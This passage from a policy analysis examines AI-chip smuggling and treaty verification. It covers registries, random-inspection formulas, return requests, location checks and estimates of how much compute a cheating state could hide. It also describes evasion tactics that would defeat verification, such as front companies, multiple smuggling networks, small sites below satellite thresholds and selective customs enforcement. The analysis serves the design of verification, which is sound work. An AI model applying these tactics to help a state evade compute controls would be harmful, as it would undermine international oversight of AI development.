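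CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS keep such a registry for exported chips, and that owners report any chips they resell, destroy or lose. BIS could start the registry by requiring an export licence, which it would normally grant if the exporter supplied the data. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend a BIS registry. They want it to include re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every foreign government and reseller would cooperate. A treaty could require that cooperation.

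If a registry counts a sale as soon as the seller reports it, a smuggler can invent a buyer. A better rule would keep the seller responsible for the chips until the buyer has confirmed receipt and somebody has checked that the buyer exists. Under that rule, Hsu could still have lied to Lenovo about his customer, but he would have been the registered holder of 480 H100s, and inspectors could at any time have asked him to produce them.

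A chip registry under a treaty would correct the main weakness of the current rules, under which each seller closely checks only its own customer. But it would slow secondhand sales, and owners of old stock might prefer not to register it.

The registry's last entry for each chip would record its destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists verifying the decommissioning of obsolete chips among the problems that have no purely technical fix. Inspectors would have to see the remains, because otherwise a state could report working chips as failed and keep them.

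### How many chips to inspect

CNAS got its figure of 229 inspections from a formula that works for any share of missing chips. If a share *m* of the registered chips is missing and inspectors choose *n* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing chip ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips in a registry are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is almost the same whether the registry lists a million chips or a hundred million.

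But a covert program would need far less than 1% of the world's chips. The next table applies the formula to the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

| Missing chips | Share of the total | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 202,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 29,000 | 0.14% | 2,100 |
| 13,000 | 0.064% | 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,500 |

The 100-day training run used throughout would need 29,000 H100s or 13,000 B200s. Inspectors could detect a diversion on that scale with a few thousand checks, but a program that needed only 1,000 chips would be very hard to find this way. If the world had twice as many chips, finding the same 13,000 would take twice as many checks.

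Inspectors can get by with fewer checks if they concentrate on risky owners. If they could narrow the search to 2 million chips and all 29,000 missing ones were among them, about 200 checks would be enough. CNAS likewise suggests fewer inspections for trusted cloud companies. This makes sense for export controls, where the likely smugglers are obscure resellers. It is riskier under a treaty, because a state could take chips from its most respected cloud company. Every owner should therefore face some chance of a check.

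Random checks cover only registered chips, so if a factory hid 38,000 dies among its rejects, no sample would ever include them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to verify an AI agreement. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Information from people is probably the most useful for finding unregistered chips, since a monitoring device on a registered chip records nothing about an unregistered one.

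### What one missing chip proves

If 300 checks turn up one missing chip, the registry is wrong about that chip. The owner may have smuggled it, thrown it away after it failed, or moved it to another building without telling anyone.

Finding one missing chip in 300 checks also reveals little about the scale of the problem. That rate would mean about 67,000 of 20.2 million chips were missing, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1,700 to 370,000. Finding none missing is not very reassuring either, because if 29,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would fail to detect any of them about 65% of the time.

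Innocent mistakes make the formula much less useful. If half a percent of all entries were wrong for harmless reasons, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing chip even if nobody had smuggled any. Inspectors would then have to judge whether more chips were missing than usual. Even if they knew the usual error rate exactly, they would need about 30,000 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing another 29,000 missing chips, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If honest owners kept perfect records, inspectors would need only 2,100 checks.

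A missing chip would be useful mainly as a lead, because the registry would show who last held it and inspectors could go straight to that company's other chips. If a front company like Company-1 had sent four-fifths of its chips to China, inspectors who checked two of its chips at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. They would have to test the chips, though, in case some were dummies.

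### Asking owners to send chips in

A cheap way to carry out these checks is to select chips at random and give their owners a day or two to send them in. CNAS estimated that this would cost $200 a chip for two-way shipping and staff time, plus about $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mostly for staff at 30 US commercial offices. The offices could handle 30,000 chips a year.

CNAS recommended checking one chip in 2,000 each year. With a million chips in circulation, that would give a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips within any six-month period. With 20.2 million chips, the same rate would require about 10,000 requests a year, ten times the number of end-use checks BIS made in 2021, and would cost about $13 million. Sending inspectors to that many data centers would cost far more.

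The estimate is from 2023, when single chips were easier to remove. Nvidia's newest racks put several chips on one board, so an owner might have to send in the whole board, and insurance alone could cost more than $200. But even at $2,000 a check, 10,000 checks would cost $20 million, less than the price of 50 B300 servers.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption for data centers, which already replace chips that fail. CNAS would exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. The exemption is sensible for universities and small companies, but smugglers would quickly learn the threshold, and the exemption would have to end if small orders multiplied.

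The 48-hour deadline is the weakest part of the method. It is meant to be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China, but Hong Kong is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, so a smuggler might retrieve one chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else. An owner would find it harder still to meet simultaneous requests for dozens of chips.

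Return requests would help much less if a treaty member had diverted its own registered chips to a secret site within its borders. The state could unplug a requested chip and drive it to the inspectors' office, losing the use of it for a few days. The return would show that the chip was probably in the right country, but not which building it was in. To confirm the building, inspectors have to go there without giving the owner time to prepare, or use landmarks very close by.

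### The two systems side by side

| | US export controls, December 2026 | Universal registry under a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Mainly chips that cross a border, change hands abroad or serve Chinese customers | All covered chips in member states, including at home |
| Sellers | Lose revenue if they refuse a doubtful buyer | Remain responsible until the buyer confirms receipt |
| Transit states | Asked to support another country's law | Enforce their own law, with access to records |
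| Resale inside China | Legal under Chinese law | Illegal, if China is a member |
| Chinese-made chips | No count | Count at the factory, if China admits inspectors |
| Privacy | US agencies hold the records | Other governments may learn who owns chips and where |

A treaty would add more information about Chinese-made chips than about any others. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have produced between 560,000 and 1.1 million H100e of computing power. The difference between those figures, 540,000 H100e, is more than 18 times what the covert program in the example needs. Export controls can slow this production by restricting tools and parts, but they do not reveal where the finished chips go. Factory accounting in China could, so Beijing might refuse it, or agree only if Chinese inspectors could do the same at factories that supply Nvidia.

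Sellers respond to pressure under either system. Nvidia announced expanded export control and national security programs the week its newly reinstated chief executive was due to testify to Congress (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). A registry would maintain some of that pressure when Congress was not paying attention, because missing chips would stay on the record of whoever last sold or held them. A seller could still accept a false confirmation from a buyer it wanted to keep, so an independent party would have to check large new customers.

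Transit states would have more reason to cooperate if they had joined the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that countries share an interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as they do with uranium. Malaysia might accept that purpose more easily than the American aim of slowing China. As a member, it would also have its own copy of the records Johari asked for. But smuggling would still be profitable under a treaty, and officials in member states can take bribes as easily as officials in states that tolerate smuggling.

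Privacy could be harder to settle than the technical design. A full registry would show competitors how much computing power a company has, and show foreign militaries where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter rivals by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, possibly with physical attacks on data centers. A government that takes this threat seriously will not want to disclose where its data centers are.

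Cryptography offers a partial solution. Each country could publish a code computed separately for each entry in its registry. Nobody could read the entry from the code, and if the country later altered the entry, the two would no longer match. Inspectors would pick codes at random, and the country would reveal only those entries. A round of 4,700 checks would reveal about 0.02% of a list of 20.2 million. But inspectors could no longer search the whole list for oddities, such as an unknown company in Bangkok that had just bought $2.5 billion of servers.

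### Whether a treaty would shrink the black market

A treaty would probably put many of today's smugglers out of business if it also let Chinese companies buy registered chips legally. Most of the known demand comes from companies that want to build products and pay double for smuggled servers because they cannot buy equivalent ones legally. Few would risk buying from smugglers if they could order the same server from Nvidia and register it. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, which supports this, though the H20 was a much weaker chip. If the United States kept its export controls alongside the treaty, the shortage would continue, and so would much of the black market.

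A smaller market would also make a covert program easier to notice. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 280,000 chips to China in 2025. A program buying 13,000 B200s would have made up less than 5% of that trade, but nearly half of it if the trade had been 90% smaller. The program would then have fewer brokers to hire and fewer other buyers to blend in with.

Banning resale in China would shrink the market but also make it harder to measure. Dealers could no longer advertise banned servers, sign ordinary contracts for them or let customers use them as security for loans. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese market comes from those advertisements, contracts and loan filings.

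None of this binds the government that enforces the ban. In June 2026, Chinese customs was holding back H200s that Washington had licensed, which shows that it can stop chips when Beijing wants it to. The same officers could let a state program's shipments through while stopping everyone else's. Police could shut down private dealers but spare the few who supply the program. A cheating state might gain from enforcing the treaty strictly against its own companies, because the arrests would look like good faith and reduce competition for smuggled chips.

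A covert program might also buy chips from countries outside the treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would normally bar members from selling chips to non-members, which could work while nearly all advanced chips come from a few member countries. It would not affect chips that a non-member already had, and a large data-center industry outside the treaty could sell thousands of them. Refusing all sales would also cut off honest countries that had not signed, so members would face pressure to make exceptions.

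The nuclear precedent is discouraging. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, both members. The network used companies in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts, and operated for well over a decade before Western intelligence agencies broke it up. Khan's customers needed thousands of specialized parts and years of engineering before they could enrich any uranium, whereas a covert AI program would buy finished servers that work on delivery.

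## How much a determined state could obtain under each regime

A state that organized its own smuggling for two years might obtain about 1.3 million H100e under today's export controls. It might obtain 640,000 if location verification were also required for new chips, and 190,000 under a treaty with a universal registry and inspections. These totals come from an illustrative calculation in which several inputs are guesses, so the order of the three regimes is more reliable than the totals. Even the smallest total is more than six times the amount needed for the 10²⁶-operation training run.

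### Published estimates

Few people have tried to estimate what a state could hide under a treaty. The most relevant attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, has the United States and China put their AI chips under joint inspection. The group estimates that a Chinese diversion effort starting a year before the deal would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate is quoted in a discussion under the group's *Additional research for Plan A*.

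The median estimate in the same discussion is 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance of detection. That median falls within the interval only if the world has more than 107 million H100e when the deal begins, about twice today's stock. With today's stock, the interval would be roughly 50,000 to 740,000 H100e. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that further work could improve the analysis a lot.

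*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, describes the result as finding 98.5% of existing chips and missing 1.5%. It then says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection. That is a much stronger claim, because only about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has landed in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A hoard of 1.4% of the world's computing power would therefore equal about a seventh of what has landed there.

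Koopmanschap and Barten treat the total number of chips that nobody can trace to an owner, about a million, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A state would have to own nearly all of those chips to reach that limit.

### A network that closes when caught

Suppose a smuggling network sends consignments one at a time. Each has the same chance *p* of exposure, and the network closes the first time it is caught. To complete exactly *k* consignments, it has to succeed *k* times and then fail once, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*. Averaging over every possible *k* gives:

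average consignments completed = (1 − *p*) / *p*

| Chance of exposure per consignment | One network | Ten networks | One network, discovery four consignments late | Chance that the first three all get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 190 | 24 | 86% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 14 | 73% |
| 20% | 4 | 40 | 9 | 51% |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 6 | 13% |

Enforcers gain most from raising the chance of exposure when it is low. Raising it from 5% to 10% reduces the average number of consignments a network completes by ten, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces the average by half a consignment. These averages overstate what a typical network achieves, because a few lucky networks run for a very long time. At 5%, half of all networks complete 13 consignments or fewer.

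The risk of exposure limits supply less if a state runs several networks at once and investigators who catch one can't trace the others. Ten networks that each have a 50% chance of exposure deliver as much as one network with a chance of about 9%.

Delayed detection increases deliveries by the largest proportion when each consignment has a high chance, *p*, of being exposed. If investigators stop the exposed consignment at the border, the network delivers an average of (1 − *p*) / *p* consignments. If they learn about it only after *L* more have arrived, the exposed one also gets through, and the average rises to 1/*p* + *L*. With a four-consignment delay, a network facing a 50% chance of exposure per consignment delivers an average of six consignments instead of one. At 5%, the same delay raises the average by only about a quarter, from 19 to 24.

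Smuggling networks sometimes keep operating after they are caught. The group around Hao Global lost 32 boards in Atlanta in February 2025 and was still shipping in May.

If a state under a treaty cannot tolerate even one exposure that leads back to it, it can obtain only the consignments that arrive before the first exposure in any of its networks. If it sends consignments one after another, and each has a chance *p* of being exposed, the average number that arrive before then is still (1 − *p*) / *p*, whether the state uses one network or ten. More networks would help only if some of them could fail without revealing who was behind them.

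### The three regimes

The calculation uses China as the example because nearly all the smuggling data is about China. It assumes each regime starts on 1 January 2027 and runs for two years.

Expressing the results as shares requires a current figure for the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million in operation. Figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of that year. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues through 2026, companies will sell another 33 million H100e that year, bringing total sales to about 53 million.

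Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would turn 20 million into 52 million, almost the same as the earlier estimate. Both estimates rest on Epoch AI's sales data, so the comparison only checks the arithmetic. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* also does not subtract retired chips, and the intervals around most of its estimates span a factor of about two.

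The inputs for new chips are:

- Export controls as they are: the state matches the whole of the 2025 smuggling trade, which Epoch AI puts at 480,000 H100e, in each of the two years.
- Location checks on new chips: officials notice a front's missing chips about four months after its first delivery, using the 90-day and 30-day deadlines discussed earlier, and close it. Building a credible replacement takes eight months. Fronts therefore ship for a third of the time, and the state gets a third as many chips.
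- Treaty: the state sends consignments of 10,000 H100e, each with a 20% chance of exposure, and stops at the first exposure. It completes four on average.

A consignment of 10,000 H100e would be about 540 B200 servers and cost around $300 million, less than prosecutors say the Super Micro group moved in three weeks. The 20% chance of detecting a consignment is a guess, since nobody has measured it for any real network. To have that chance of picking at least one chip from this consignment, random checks would need to cover about 2,100 chips in a registry of 40 million.

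For secondhand chips, the earlier estimates suggest that about 66,000 H100e from the 2022 and 2023 sales would have no recorded holder by 2028. The calculation assumes that the state gets half of them under either form of export control, because location checks would cover only new chips, and a tenth under a treaty that also registers old stock.

The last source is stock that smugglers brought in before 2027. Epoch's median estimate of this stock was 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and another year at the 2025 rate would bring it to 1.14 million. The state is assumed to take a quarter of that from the companies that hold it. Taking much more would hurt China's own AI industry and alert many people that something was happening. Under the treaty, inspectors find half of what the state took.

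| Source (H100e) | Export controls as they are | With location checks on new chips | Treaty with registry and inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chips diverted, 2027–2028 | 960,000 | 320,000 | 40,000 |
| Secondhand chips | 33,000 | 33,000 | 7,000 |
| Smuggled before 2027 | 285,000 | 285,000 | 143,000 |
| Total | 1,278,000 | 638,000 | 190,000 |
| Share of the end-2026 world stock | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.36% |
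| Multiple of the 100-day training run | 44 | 22 | 6.6 |

The treaty result is within the AI Futures Project's interval of 0.1% to 1.4%, which is mildly reassuring, though both estimates depend heavily on judgment.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The treaty total would give a covert program about as much computing power as OpenAI had in mid-2024. The total under today's controls is slightly more than Epoch's median estimate of 1.19 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

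Location checks halve the total, but the program could still do the training run 22 times. They don't affect the 285,000 H100e already in the country, which alone would be enough for almost ten such runs.

The totals leave out chips that China makes itself. Voronoi's figures show Huawei shipping 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of 528,000, which is more than smugglers brought in. Under either form of export control, the Chinese government can use those chips without hiding them. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to count them at the factory, and any they missed would add to the 190,000.

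The treaty column also depends on inspectors covering every route by which chips could reach an undeclared site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists six. Three involve secret production, in which a state under-reports a factory's output, runs undeclared machines in a declared factory, or builds an undeclared factory. In the other three, it diverts chips from data centers and storage, from transit, or from facilities that destroy old chips. The consignment formula covers only diversion, not secret production.

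### Could inspectors find half of the hidden stock?

The weakest part of the treaty estimate is the assumption that inspectors find half of the old stock. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects parties to its draft treaty to locate large data centers within days or weeks, but it describes a secret project using undeclared chips as a significant challenge.

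Much depends on how the state houses the chips. The 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection corresponds to about 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten base it on a satellite image classifier that recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest it missed drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a very small sample, but cooling equipment plausibly explains the result. A site of 10,000 H100e usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters, while a site of 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

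Keeping 190,000 H100e in sites below 10 megawatts would take at least 19 buildings. Each would need staff and a power supply, and a training run spread across them would be slower because the chips would exchange results over long distances. The state could instead try to disguise a few large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the upper end would be difficult, and they stress that researchers have barely studied the question.

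### Late discovery

Export controls are meant to keep chips out of a country, so discovering smuggled chips after delivery is too late. Epoch estimates that a quarter of smuggled computing power is discovered, but most of the cases on its list became public after the chips had arrived, so the estimate is a poor measure of how much smuggling the controls prevented.

A treaty's second purpose is to let each party know whether the others are complying. Discovering a violation late can still serve that purpose. The other parties can demand inspections, impose penalties or restart their own programs if they can tell which state was responsible.

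*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's idea of a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. Verification deters such an adversary when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating, so the system does not have to stop every attempt. If a state would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, a chance of exposure above 10% should be enough. Three consignments, each with a 5% chance of being detected, carry a 14% chance that at least one is.

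The risk of being caught deters a state only if it thinks the consequences would outweigh the gains. A government that believed the first country to build a very powerful AI system would dominate other countries might accept a high chance of being caught later. It might also smuggle all the chips at once, or buy them before the treaty begins, so that discovery would come too late to stop the purchases.

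Late discovery also has to come before the covert program does its damage. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calculates that a program with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, discovery after two or three years leaves plenty of time to respond. But 190,000 H100e could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days, so if a single such model is the danger, discovery after two or three years would be too late.

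### A fixed hoard's shrinking share

Once the routes close, a hoard stops growing while the rest of the world keeps buying chips, and the next table shows how quickly its share falls. The range for 2027 runs from 100 million H100e, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025, to 136 million, the figure if sales keep growing 2.5-fold.

| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Share of a 660,000 H100e hoard | Share of a 190,000 H100e hoard |
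| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 20 million | 3.3% | 0.95% |
| 2026 | 53 million | 1.2% | 0.36% |
| 2027 | 100–136 million | 0.5–0.7% | 0.14–0.19% |

All the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equal about one week of current world sales of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google. Smuggled chips also fail over time. At the failure rate Meta reported, a stock of 190,000 H100e would fall to about 168,000 in two years.

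A hoard's falling share of the world's chips matters if the worry is that a cheating state will overtake everyone else, because its program would be competing with companies that had hundreds of times as much computing power. The share matters much less if the worry is someone training a model above a fixed danger level. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then after two years the same hoard could do work that would have taken nine times as many chips at the start, even as its share fell sharply.

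A hidden stock of 190,000 H100e also stops shrinking as a share of the world's chips if the treaty limits chip production. This is one reason that Plan A lets the supply of monitored chips keep growing while restricting research on better training methods, since a covert project can copy methods but not chips. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn all of them to the restricted research if the agreement broke down. A cap on production would avoid that risk.

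### The inputs that matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. The range for annual flow is Epoch's 90% interval for 2025. The other ranges are judgments.

| Input and range | Export controls | With location checks | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central case | 1.28 million | 640,000 | 190,000 |
| Annual flow, 189,000 to 1.29 million H100e | 700,000–2.9 million | 440,000–1.2 million | No change |
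| Time to replace a front, 20 months to none | No change | 480,000–1.28 million | No change |
| Exposure per treaty consignment, 50% to 5% | No change | No change | 160,000–340,000 |
| Earlier stock the state takes, 10% to 50% | 1.1–1.6 million | 470,000–920,000 | 100,000–330,000 |
| Share of that stock inspectors find, 90% to 10% | No change | No change | 75,000–300,000 |

Under export controls, the total a state could obtain depends far more on the annual flow of smuggled chips than on anything else, and even the top of the range for that flow may be too low. Epoch's figure of 480,000 H100e was about 4% of the computing power sold in 2025. The top of Grunewald and Aird's 2023 forecast was roughly the same share of controlled chips, though they thought a much lower share was likely. If smugglers kept taking 4% as sales grew, they would move about 3 million H100e in 2027 alone. The central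 case holds the flow constant because the steep rise in Chinese prices during 2026 suggests that supply has not kept up with demand.

With location checks, the number of chips a state can obtain depends on how fast it can replace a front company. If it keeps spare companies ready, with offices, leases and a few honest customers, the checks hardly reduce the supply.

Under a treaty, most of the hidden computing power would come from chips already in the country when the treaty began. On the central assumptions, each further year of smuggling at the 2025 rate before a treaty would add 60,000 H100e to what the state could hide, compared with the 40,000 it could divert in the treaty's first two years.
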